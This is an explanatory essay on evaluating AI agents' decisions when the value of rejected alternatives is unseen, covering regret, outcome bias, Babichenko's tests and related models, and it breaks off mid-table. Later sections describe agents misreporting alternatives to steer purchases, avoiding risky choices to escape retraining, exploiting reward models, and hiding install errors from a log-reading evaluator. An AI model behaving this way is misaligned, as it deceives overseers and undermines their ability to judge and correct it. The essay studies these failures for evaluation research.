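# Judging an AI Agent's Choice When the Value of the Rejected Alternatives Is Unknown

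## What an evaluator needs to know to judge a choice

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, placing orders, writing to people and editing code. It chooses most of these actions itself. The evaluator judging its choices may be the agent's owner, an outside auditor, or another program whose scores train the agent. The evaluator normally sees the result of the chosen action but never sees what the other actions would have led to.

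Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent choose among three suppliers of the same part. The agent picks supplier A, and the contract proves to be worth $70,000 to the company after costs. Supplier B would have been worth $90,000 and supplier C $40,000. An evaluator who knows all three values can judge the choice with arithmetic. The agent's regret is $20,000, the amount by which its choice fell short of the best one. Picking at random, with equal chances, would have brought ($70,000 + $90,000 + $40,000) / 3, or about $66,700, on average. The agent's advantage is the amount by which it beat that average, about $3,300.

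Now suppose the evaluator no longer knows the 90 and the 40, and knows only that A brought 70 and that contracts of this sort are worth between 0 and 100. The regret could then be anything from 0 to 30. The advantage could be anything from −20 to about +46.7, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent did better than a blind pick.

The two measures also respond differently to bad alternatives. If C had been worth 10 instead of 40, the advantage would have risen to 13.3 while the regret stayed at 20. Bad alternatives make a choice look better when an evaluator compares it with the average, but not when the evaluator compares it with the best option.

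### The terms and their symbols

Let s stand for the situation in which the agent chooses, a for an action, and r for the reward at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total reward of a run, or return, is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and E[…] means an average over all possible random outcomes.

| Term | Meaning | Symbols | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|---|
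| Policy | The rule by which an agent picks actions, often a set of probabilities | π(a ∣ s) | Blind picking: 1/3 for each supplier |
| Trajectory | The full sequence of actions and observations in one run | s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, … | Quotes, emails, signature, deliveries |
| Value | The expected total reward from a situation, or from taking a given action in it | V(s) = E[G ∣ s]; Q(s, a) = E[G ∣ s, a] | V = 66.7 under blind picking; Q = 70 for A |
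| Regret | The value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken | max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| Advantage | The value of an action minus the average value of what the policy would do | Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | 70 − 66.7 = 3.3 |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened had the agent taken a different action | Y(b), for an action b not taken | B's 90 and C's 40 |
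| Reward model | A model that predicts the evaluator's score and then serves as the training signal | R(s, a) ≈ the evaluator's score | Predicted rating of "signed with A" |

An evaluator's ignorance affects training through the reward model. Developers usually collect people's preferences, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can exploit the proxy's inaccuracies (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). If the people who rated the purchase had never heard of B, the reward model learns to give A high scores.

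### Why each decision yields one outcome

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write Y(d) for the outcome that would follow decision d, and D for the actual decision. The purchase has three potential outcomes, Y(A) = 70, Y(B) = 90 and Y(C) = 40. The record contains only Y(D), which here is 70. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review of the statistical literature, treats the unrecorded outcomes as missing data and traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work.

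More diligence would not reveal how the rejected alternatives would have turned out. Once the company signs with A, it has spent the money and filled the need. It can order from B next month, but that is a new decision, with different prices and stock.

A randomised trial solves this problem only for groups of purchases. Suppose the company assigns several hundred purchases to A or B at random. A's contracts turn out to be worth 50 half the time and 90 half the time, and B's are worth 70 or 110, so B is better by 20 on average. B could be better by 20 on every purchase. It could also bring 110 where A would have brought 50, and 70 where A would have brought 90, which would make B better by 60 on half the purchases and worse by 20 on the rest. The trial's data would look the same either way. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the general point about treatments, as in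 medicine, that the probability of harm can't be determined without both outcomes for the same case. So a trial can rank suppliers or purchasing policies and still leave open whether the agent was right about this purchase.

Anyone defending a choice that went badly can always say that the alternative would have gone worse. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, notes that no empirical observation can confirm or refute this claim. He also concludes that an observer cannot infer regret from what happened.

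### A good outcome and a good decision

So far each supplier has had one fixed value, but the outcome usually depends on chance too. Suppose B would bring 90 if a port stayed open and only 10 if it closed, and the odds at signing were even. B's value at signing was then 50. A, at a safe 70, was the best choice, and it remained the best choice even after the port stayed open and B would have brought 90. The agent's regret for choosing A is zero when measured by the values at signing, and 20 when measured in hindsight.

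*Global Bandits* (2015) defines regret as the difference between expected rewards, while *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) compares the results a learner actually got with those of the best fixed action in hindsight. Only the difference in expected rewards measures how good the decision was when the agent made it.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split a return exactly along this line. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent, and give those moves an advantage of their own:

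G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [Adv(sₜ, aₜ) + γ · Luck(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Luck is the value of the situation that actually followed minus the average value of the situations that could have followed. For example, an agent gambles on B and gets 90 (with γ = 1). Picking blindly was worth (70 + 50 + 40) / 3, or 53.3. Choosing B was worth 3.3 less, and the luck of finding the port open added 40. These three parts sum to 90, which is an excellent result even though the decision was below average.

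Even with the formula, the evaluator still needs the missing numbers, because every term on the right is an average over events that mostly did not happen. Pan and Schölkopf estimate the terms from many trajectories and can guarantee a unique answer only if the recorded behaviour had some chance of producing every possible transition.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they know all the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. One was a physician's decision to operate on a man's heart, at an 8% risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The sample was small, but later studies found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with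 692 people and found a larger effect, which persisted among those who said that outcomes should not count. Each person saw only one version of the story and so could not repeat a remembered answer, which probably explains some of the increase. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), with over 2,000 people, the average ratings for a similar story were 1.66 after a good outcome and 0.88 after a bad one.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests that showing evaluators how the rejected alternative would have turned out does not remove outcome bias. A man takes a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and then learns how the gamble, decided by a roulette wheel, would have ended. Participants knew the odds, but on a scale from −30 to 30 they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. An evaluator needs to know the alternative's value at the moment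 of choice, and its single realised outcome is a noisy substitute for that value.

Language models make a related mistake when they write notes for their own later use. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools. In the log of past runs, one tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. A model read a scripted run in which the better tool failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model saw the log and the reported failure, then named the tool it would use next. With that lesson in memory, it named the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note.

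These are averages over 11 models, and for five of them the effect was small or absent. Some of the 11.6% may not be error, because a recent failure is some reason to suspect a fault when the log doesn't include a statement that failures were independent. The effect was about 4 percentage points with that statement and about 18 without it.

Success can also mislead an evaluator. Developers usually grade coding agents by whether the final code passes its tests, but that alone doesn't distinguish careful runs from lucky ones. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent succeeded through blind retries, skipped checks or similar disorder. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The label depends on a cutoff in a score that partly measures similarity to other successful runs, so a sound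 but unusual run could be mislabeled.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the steps of customer-support runs and had a language model judge the runs from only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text as for the faultless originals. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but its flags carried no information about the faults.

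Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result can fairly lower an evaluator's opinion when the decision-maker knew things the evaluator did not, because the result is then a clue to what the decision-maker knew. How much weight the outcome deserves depends on what the evaluator doesn't know.

### Three kinds of ignorance

In the supplier example, an evaluator may know that B exists and have its quote on file without knowing that its contract would have been worth 90. This is the ordinary missing-data problem. Past purchases can help with it only if they satisfy overlap, which Liu and colleagues list among the standard assumptions. Overlap means that in each kind of case, every decision under study had some chance of being made. If no agent ever bought this part from B, even a large set of purchase records won't show what buying it from B would have been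 worth.

The evaluator may also not know that an alternative exists. If there were a fourth supplier, D, worth 120, that nobody had considered, the agent's regret would be 50, and its advantage would fall to −10 because a blind pick among the four suppliers averages 80. No amount of data about A, B and C would reveal this. Baron and Hershey remark that "there may have been a better option" is as good an argument after a success as after a failure, but that people are more likely to think of it after a failure. So if an agent reliably returns a decent 70, nobody may ever look for D.

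Finally, the evaluator's value for B may come from the agent. Suppose the agent drew up the shortlist and reported that B would be worth about 55. The evaluator would then calculate a regret of 0 and an advantage of 15, when the true figures are 20 and 3.3. The result would be the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or lied. If the agent's maker earns a commission from A, the agent has an opportunity for steering, which means guiding a user toward an option that serves someone else's interest.

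The usual advice to ignore the outcome and judge the reasoning is weakest here, because the agent supplied the facts behind its reasoning. Baron and Hershey say that judging by results is most useful when the evaluator has little other information, especially if decision-makers have a motive to deceive. But the evaluator can use A's result of 70 to check only what the agent claimed about A, not what it claimed about B.

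### Ways to fill the gap

Evaluators can estimate the value of the rejected alternatives from records of earlier decisions, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. They can try an alternative by restoring a saved state of the run and letting it continue from a different action, which is easy in a software sandbox but mostly impossible with a signed contract. They can judge the agent's reasoning by scoring its steps based on what it knew at the time, as process supervision does. They can wait for the outcome before giving feedback, which shows the result of the chosen action, A, but not what the rejected alternatives, B and C, would have brought. Or they can have a person or a model estimate what B would have brought and score A against that estimate.

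## Theoretical results on telling better decision-makers from worse ones

An evaluator who cannot learn how supplier B would have performed can ask an easier question instead, which is whether the agent, over many purchases, shows more knowledge of suppliers than a rival who would sometimes have chosen differently. Answering this doesn't require knowing the value of any single rejected alternative, and Babichenko works out when the record alone is enough.

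In Babichenko's model, a decision-maker picks one of n options in every period and an adviser recommends one. The evaluator sees both picks, but only the outcome of the decision-maker's. When the picks differ, nobody learns what the adviser's option would have brought. He has governments and oppositions in mind, since voters live with the government's policies but don't see the opposition's proposals carried out.

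One of the two is more informed, and the evaluator doesn't know which. Being more informed means knowing everything the other person knows and something besides, and the extra knowledge must at times change which option is best. Write V*(k) for the expected outcome of the best option given knowledge k. The condition is then

E[V*(what the less informed person knows)] < E[V*(what the more informed person knows)]

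An adviser whose private information never changes the best choice does not count as more informed. If the decisions change from period to period, the more informed adviser's advantage must stay above some fixed amount, because an advantage that shrank fast enough might never show in the record.

The evaluator applies a scoring test, which assigns a number to every possible combination of decision, advice and outcome and averages the numbers over all periods. The evaluator selects the decision-maker if the average is positive, the adviser if it is negative, and whichever of them the evaluator named in advance if it is zero. The test identifies the more informed person if that person can guarantee being selected in either role. Scoring tests are less restrictive than they seem, because Babichenko shows that, apart from how ties are handled, they are the only tests that use only the frequency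 of each combination and always select the same person over all periods as they do over the odd-numbered and even-numbered periods when those two agree.

### Honest people can leave identical records

Suppose at first that neither the decision-maker nor the adviser cares about winning, so she takes the option she thinks best and he recommends the one he thinks best. A safe option always brings 2, and a risky one brings either 1 or 3, so the risky option is better whenever the chance of a 3 is above one half. Babichenko constructs two worlds, each with three equally common kinds of period. The fractions are each person's estimate of the chance of a 3.

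| Kind of period | World where the adviser knows more | World where the decision-maker knows more | Record in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on safe | Decision-maker 2/5, adviser 0 | Decision-maker 2/5, adviser 2/5 | Both pick safe, outcome 2 |
| Disagreement | Decision-maker 2/5, adviser 4/5 | Decision-maker 2/5, adviser 3/5 | Decision-maker picks safe, adviser risky, outcome 2 |
| Agreement on risky | Decision-maker 4/5, adviser 4/5 | Decision-maker 4/5, adviser 3/5 | Both pick risky, outcome 3 four times in five |

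The evaluator sees only the last column, so no amount of data can distinguish the two worlds, even though the correct verdicts in them are opposite. Taking the adviser's advice when the two disagreed would have raised the expected outcome from 2 to 2.6 in the world where he knows more, but lowered it from 2 to 1.8 in the world where the decision-maker knows more. Over all periods, she averages 2.2 in both worlds, while the adviser in her place would have averaged 2.4 in the first and about 2.13 in the second.

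*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) describes the same problem in bail hearings, where a judge weighs preventing crime against needlessly burdening the people arrested.

### A test for people who want to win

Now suppose that both people care only about being selected, which Babichenko calls an extreme assumption. If they choose at the same time, their strategic behavior makes it possible to identify the better decision-maker from a record that would otherwise be uninformative.

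His test pays the decision-maker for matching the adviser. With outcomes u that are all positive, the score in each period is

s = u if the two picks match, and s = −u/(n − 1) if they differ.

The decision-maker tries to match, the adviser tries to avoid a match, and ties go to the decision-maker. The stakes depend on the outcome of the option she takes, which she controls and the adviser does not.

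A decision-maker chooses between two options with expected outcomes e₁ and e₂, picking option 1 with probability α. If the adviser names option 1, her expected score is αe₁ − (1 − α)e₂. If he names option 2, the sign is reversed. He can therefore make her expected score negative unless αe₁ = (1 − α)e₂, which holds for exactly one value of α. With more options, she must likewise pick each with a probability proportional to 1/e, so she picks the best option least often.

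A decision-maker who knows more than the adviser also knows what he believes. She can play the mix that fits his beliefs, which holds her expected score at zero whatever he does, and she wins the tie. Oddly, she doesn't need to use her extra knowledge.

An adviser who knows more than she does can distinguish situations that look the same to her but call for different mixes. In the world above where he knows more, she puts the chance of a 3 at 2/5 in two kinds of period, while he knows that the risky option is worth 1 in the first kind and 2.6 in the second. To be safe from him, she would have to pick the safe option a third of the time in the first kind and about 57% of the time in the second. Her best compromise is to pick it 57% of the time in both, which still loses her about 0.35 per period in these periods, or 0.23 averaged over all periods. In the world where she knows more, she can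 keep her average at zero or above. The matching score therefore distinguishes these two worlds, which were indistinguishable under honest behaviour.

Babichenko also gives a version that ends after T periods, in which the evaluator selects the decision-maker if her total score is at least −T^(3/4). The chance of a wrong verdict falls rapidly as T grows, but the proof covers the case of a better-informed adviser only once T reaches 16/δ⁴, where δ is the amount he can win per period. If δ is 0.23, that means roughly 5,500 decisions. Shorter records may well be enough in practice.

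### What the test does to the decisions

The decision-maker now picks the best option least often. Babichenko's simplest illustration has two options whose values everyone knows, K and 1. If K is 9, her probability α of taking the better option has to satisfy 9α = 1 − α, so she takes it only 10% of the time and averages 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Flipping a coin would have averaged 5. If she took the better option more often, she would lose the contest, because the adviser would name the other one and she would then lose 9 points on every mismatch.

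The loss depends on how far apart the options are in value. With options worth 2 and 2.6, the same test leaves her with about 87% of the best attainable outcome.

Other scoring tests can do better than this one, but not by much in the worst case. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the more informed person and guarantee more than half of the outcome the decision-maker could have achieved by deciding well, and a coin flip already guarantees half.

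To follow the proof with numbers, suppose the safe option yields 100 and the risky one yields 1,000,000 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Any scoring test that identifies the more informed person either leads to even worse decisions than those described below or makes the decision-maker choose at random, taking the risky option with probability 1/(1 + L(p)). L is linear in p because the score for a risky choice is an average over its two outcomes, and L cannot be negative.

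At p = 0.01, the risky option is worth about 10,000. To get more than half of that, she must take it at least about half the time, so L can be at most about 1 there. But a straight line that is about 1 at p = 0.01 and not negative at p = 1 can be only slightly above 1 at p = 0. So when everyone knows the risky option will bring 1, she still takes it about half the time and averages about 50 when she could have had 100.

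### Who moves first

The matching score fails when one person sees the other's pick before choosing. An adviser who speaks second can win by always naming the option the first person did not pick, however little he knows. Babichenko proves that when the two choose in sequence, no scoring test identifies the more informed person in every environment, even if the same decision problem repeats forever.

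The reason is that the score can use the outcome of only one option. Whoever moves second can always keep the score at zero without knowing anything, so ties would have to go to whoever moves first. The score would then have to change exactly where option 1 stops being better than option 2. That boundary depends on the values of both options, so the score cannot locate it from that outcome alone.

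If one option is safe, the evaluator already knows its value and can compare the two options after seeing the outcome of the risky one. Whether the evaluator can tell who is better informed then depends on the order of moves. Suppose that the adviser speaks first. If the decision-maker then plays safe, the evaluator scores the period zero. If she takes the risky option, the score is the adviser's regret, which is the safe value minus the outcome if he recommended risk, and the outcome minus the safe value if he recommended safety. Ties go to the adviser. A better-informed adviser gives good advice, so the decision-maker can't show that he was wrong. A better-informed decision-maker takes the risky option whenever she knows that his advice is wrong, which reveals his error to the evaluator.

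Identifying herself lowers her payoff, though. In the table's world where she knows more, she scores highest by taking the risky option in the disagreements, where it is worth 1.8, and refusing it where it is worth 2.6. She would then average about 1.93 per period, less than if she always played safe.

If the decision-maker moves first, identification is impossible again. She can choose the safe option in every period, and an adviser who knows the risky option was better cannot prove it, because the evaluator never sees the risky option's outcome.

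Babichenko extends part of this to nearly any test, requiring only that the contest it creates has an equilibrium. Suppose the safe option brings 2 and the risky one brings 1 or 3 with equal chances. The decision-maker gets a signal that is right three times in four, and she takes the risky option when the signal is good. The adviser either knows nothing, or sees her signal and, whenever it is bad, also learns what the risky option would bring. In the second case, his private knowledge concerns only periods in which she plays safe and the risky option's result is not observed. An ignorant adviser can therefore wait until she plays safe, act a quarter of the time as if he knew the risky option would have brought 3, and leave the same kind of record as the knowledgeable one. So when the decision-maker moves first, no such test can both identify the more informed person and keep her making the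 best decisions. It is an open problem whether a more general test could at least identify that person when the two move in sequence.

### Ways around the limits

For simultaneous choices, the evaluator can identify better decision-makers without sacrificing good decisions by testing rarely. Babichenko suggests running the matching contest only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 100 tests in the first 10,000 periods. To give the decision-maker a reason to decide well in the other periods, the evaluator ignores the contest with a small probability and instead bases her chance of selection on how good the outcomes in those periods were. In the long run her decisions are as good as they can be, and the verdict is wrong only with that small probability. However, collecting 5,500 test periods on this schedule would take about 30 million periods, so an evaluator who needs a faster verdict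 would have to test more often and accept more bad decisions.

A simpler method is to have the two people take turns as the decision-maker. Each then builds up a record of observed outcomes, and the evaluator can keep the person with the higher average. To win, a person only needs to make good decisions. The two should face comparable decisions, which the evaluator can arrange by choosing at random who decides in each period.

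In Babichenko's third variant, the evaluator also asks both people to forecast the outcome of the option the decision-maker takes, and selects the person with the smaller average squared error. An adviser who doesn't know her choice gives a forecast for every option. A forecast's expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the true mean, so honest forecasts do best and the person who knows more has the smaller expected error. In the world from the table where the decision-maker knows more, she forecasts 2.6 for the risky option when she takes it and the adviser forecasts 2.2, which makes his expected squared error larger by 0.16.

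In the other world the two would tie, because she takes the risky option only when both put the chance of a 3 at 4/5. His sketch doesn't say who wins ties, but in this example the adviser must win them. The evaluator can check every forecast that matters, because the forecasts concern only the action taken.

### Why one forecaster is not enough

This method fails with a single forecaster, because the forecasts influence which action the evaluator sees. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. Someone will take whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. Action 1 succeeds with probability 50% and action 2 with 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Honest forecasts lead to action 1 and an expected score of about −0.69. If the forecaster falsely puts action 1 at 20%, the person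 takes action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. The false forecast halves the person's chance of success, but the forecast recorded for the action they took is honest.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each with their own score minus the other's. An easily predicted action raises both scores equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision toward it. If the decision-maker relies on the more favourable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium they choose the best action and the forecasts for it are honest. Honesty about the untaken actions doesn't affect the forecasters' rewards.

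In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained prediction models whose forecasts influenced the choice. With ordinary scoring, accuracy averaged over all actions rose early and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With the two-forecaster scoring, both kept improving. The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things, while Babichenko assumes that one knows more. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other fixes for the single-forecaster case, including giving every action some chance of selection and scoring against a proxy outcome.

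Even when forecasts influence nothing, as with the weather, a lone forecaster is hard to test. One natural test is calibration, which checks whether it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of about 70%. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts two results about this test. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true process eventually passes. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass, on every possible sequence of weather, by randomising the forecasts. The same weakness affects every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way.

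According to Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, there are tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but they need predictions that depend on data not yet observed. Their 2009 test goes further and requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory, including what they would have forecast after events that never happened. This test offers limited protection, because an ignorant forecaster can still make rejection unlikely if they know a finite list of candidate processes that includes the true one.

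Calibration measures can also give an informed expert a reason to misreport their beliefs. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who looks better calibrated by reporting a tumour risk other than the one they believe. Squared error gives no reason to misreport, but it is a poor measure of calibration.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true process, within a fixed finite time and without any counterfactual predictions. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison Of Experts*, qualify this result by noting that the test can fail to pick the informed expert only when the two experts' forecasts are close.

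These tests use the likelihood ratio. Suppose one forecaster says 80% every day, the other says 50%, and it rains on 8 days out of 10. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each dry day by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so after ten days the ratio is almost 7 in favour of the first forecaster. To ensure that their test never prefers the wrong expert, Kavaler and Smorodinsky let the evaluator wait indefinitely and sometimes return no verdict. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks each expert's calibration separately for each set of forecasts that the others made.

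Babichenko's decision-makers are in a worse position than weather forecasters. Their choices determine what the evaluator sees, whereas a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. They may also have to make bad choices to win a comparison, while forecasters can usually win by forecasting as well as possible.

An evaluator who mainly wants good decisions may not need to know who is informed. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski design contracts that protect the expert from dismissal for some initial periods, then dismiss him permanently if the client's average payoff falls below what her default actions would have earned. If neither side discounts the future, an informed expert brings the client nearly the best attainable payoff, and an ignorant one leaves her almost as well off as the default would have. But in their model the client learns the true state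 of the world after each period, so she can calculate what the default would have earned. A company that signed with supplier A can't calculate what it would have earned with supplier B in this way, because it doesn't have the information.

### An AI agent and a second model

Babichenko does not write about AI, so applying his results to an AI agent whose choices a second model checks is an interpretation. On that reading, the usual arrangement, in which the second model reads the agent's choice and then comments on it, is unfavourable. The second model is then an adviser who moves second, and under that order his tests fail even when one option is safe. A developer can avoid this by making the second model commit to its own pick before it sees the agent's, an order that is hard to impose on an opposition party.

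Some of his assumptions fit AI agents well. An agent that signs contracts or sends emails leaves one observed outcome per decision, and it may make thousands of similar decisions. It is also reasonable to assume that a model wants to be selected if its training or continued use depends on the evaluator's verdict. Researchers study this situation directly in work on career concerns and reward learning. The honest case applies to a model that just picks the option it estimates to be best, and in that case a better and a worse agent can have identical records.

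The assumption about knowledge fits less well, because two models with different training and tools will usually each know something the other doesn't, and then neither is more informed in Babichenko's sense. A developer could come closer to meeting the assumption by giving the second model the agent's full transcript plus one more source of information. The matching score also requires both models to pick from a fixed list of options, while agents often compose their actions freely. The evaluator also has to measure the outcomes independently, because if the agent reports how well its own contract went, any inaccuracy in the report will affect the scores.

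These limits are easier to get around for software than for governments. A company can randomly assign half of its purchases to each of two models and compare the results, or require a forecast with every purchase and score it when the deliveries arrive. It can also replay a decision in a sandbox and observe the outcome of the rejected alternative, so that its value is no longer unknown.

A second model can also help with facts that the first one left out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) considers a manager who must keep an old software system or deploy a new one. Either system could exceed its target (worth 10), meet it (9), have a minor failure (5) or have a major failure (0). With the full forecast, the expected value is 7.6 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one. If the expert lumps the two kinds of failure together and the manager assumes they are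 equally likely, the expected values become 7.1 and 7.825, and the manager wrongly deploys the new system.

They prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single expert supply the simplest forecast that still contains everything relevant, because a manager who never takes the other action can't discover what the forecast for it left out. Their solution lets a second expert split the categories further. If the split changes the decision, the second expert gains and the first loses, so the first does best to include every distinction that matters. Hudson and colleagues apply this to language models that choose a few unit tests for a weaker model to use in judging code. The second expert can only add detail about the results of actions already on the list, so the comparison omits any supplier that neither model has mentioned.

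## Theoretical results on how agents profit from an evaluator's ignorance 

A company's accounts show the loss when a manager signs a bad contract, but not the profit forgone when a manager turns down a good one. People whose pay depends on visible results therefore have reasons to favour some projects that are largely unrelated to the projects' value.

Economists call this motive career concerns. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a manager whose talent is unknown to everyone, including the manager. Employers estimate it from past results and set the next wage accordingly, so a bad year lowers later pay even if the contract has no bonus clause. The firm cares about how much money a project earns, while the manager cares about how it changes employers' estimate of their talent, and Holmstrom notes that the two may be only weakly related.

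Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, modeled how career concerns affect investment. A manager who is willing to work hard may still turn down a profitable project because it would reveal how able he is. The best contract in their model insures him with a wage that rises when his results raise the market's estimate of his talent but doesn't fall when they lower it. This protection makes him want to invest too much, so the owners often have to ration his capital. Career concerns can therefore lead to too few risky projects or too many, depending on the contract.

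### Projects that nobody proposes

In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) study an adviser who wants exactly the same projects as her company but still holds some back. She privately estimates a project's chance of success, then recommends either the project or doing nothing, and the company follows her recommendation. In their numerical example, a success brings the company 10 and a failure costs it 10, so it wants every project with a better than even chance of success. The adviser has a small stake with the same ratio of gain to loss. She is equally likely to have high or low ability, and neither she nor the market knows which.

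Suppose the market expects her to recommend every project with more than a 50% chance of success. By their formulas, a success then raises the market's probability that she is able from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. If she recommends a project whose chance is exactly 50%, that probability falls to 48% on average, while saying nothing keeps it at 50%. It falls because the market judges her against all the projects that such an adviser would recommend, which succeed 62.5% of the time, and a borderline project is less likely to succeed. She ends up recommending only projects with a chance above about 52.5%, and the company never hears of the profitable ones just below that threshold.

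Lukyanov and colleagues prove that the company can encourage the adviser to make recommendations at lower cost by paying her after failures than after successes. Suppose it wants her to recommend every project with more than a 50.8% chance of success, the best target in the example. Those projects succeed about 63% of the time. Promising $1 after each success costs the company an average of 63 cents per recommendation, but is worth only 51 cents to an adviser with a borderline project, whom the company needs to persuade. Promising $1 after each failure costs 37 cents and is worth 49 cents to her. Paying for failure therefore costs about 39% less for the same encouragement.

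The payment doesn't have to be cash. It could be a guarantee that she keeps her job, or a rule that reviewers ask whether the recommendation was defensible when she made it. But the company should never remove her caution completely. Projects at exactly 50% only break even, so losing a few of them costs almost nothing, and tolerating slightly more caution saves on failure payments.

The result depends on the adviser not knowing her own ability. An adviser who does know it may recommend too many risky projects instead, as Lukyanov and colleagues acknowledge. The result also requires the company to commit to carrying out her recommendations. The saving can disappear if the company can lower her base salary to recover what it pays after failures.

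An expert can also avoid judgment by refusing to let a project start. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, consider clients who need an expert's favourable certificate before they can begin a project, and whose own effort affects whether it succeeds. Making effort easier for clients does not necessarily help everyone, because when clients work harder, a failure is harder to blame on them.

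To illustrate their formulas with numbers, suppose an able expert's favourable assessments are right 90% of the time, a less able expert's are right 60% of the time, and the expert is equally likely to be either type. A success raises the probability that the expert is able from 50% to 60%, however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to about 46% if the client's effort gives a good project a 40% chance of succeeding, and to about 29% if the effort gives it a 90% chance. An expert who dislikes swings in income enough will then permanently stop issuing certificates, so clients lose the projects and the public learns nothing about the expert.

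Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen for a range of parameter values, but do not say that it usually does. Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect, because it leaves the client's effort unchanged. Occasional public reports on the expert's other work would eventually reveal the expert's ability, but the delay could still leave clients worse off.

These models describe people, so applying them to AI is an interpretation. An AI agent has no wage, but its developer may retrain or replace it after visible failures. An agent that has learned to avoid this would keep buying from a familiar supplier A, because a failed contract with B would count against it, while missing out on the extra $20,000 that B might have brought would not. The evaluator could adapt the remedy by not marking the agent down when a well-reasoned choice of B fails.

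### Scores based on a partial view

In the economic models, the market draws correct conclusions from what it sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an agent learns from the feedback of an evaluator who can be wrong about what they don't see.

The evaluator compares two trajectories after seeing only part of each. Write s for a full trajectory, O(s) for the part the evaluator sees, and B(s′ ∣ o) for the probability they give to trajectory s′ after seeing o. The evaluator's estimate of the return is then

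G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ ∣ O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′.

The evaluator usually prefers the trajectory with the higher estimated return, and more reliably when the gap is larger. With enough comparisons, a standard reward model learns this estimated return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G. The agent, which sees everything, then learns to maximise its average estimated return, J_obs, instead of its average true return, J.

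A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's averages of these errors. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
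- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the evaluator's low opinion, but at a cost that makes the result worse.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week, which leaves no time to plan the coming week.

The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if training produces a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and the truly best policy is not best by J_obs, then the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. Since J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ for any policy, the trained policy must also have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

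### The log file

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log file. After installing a graphics driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit that needs the driver) with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. Hiding a failure carries an extra penalty r, because the evaluator would dislike it if they knew. The table uses r = 1, and q is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

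| What happens | What the log contains | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
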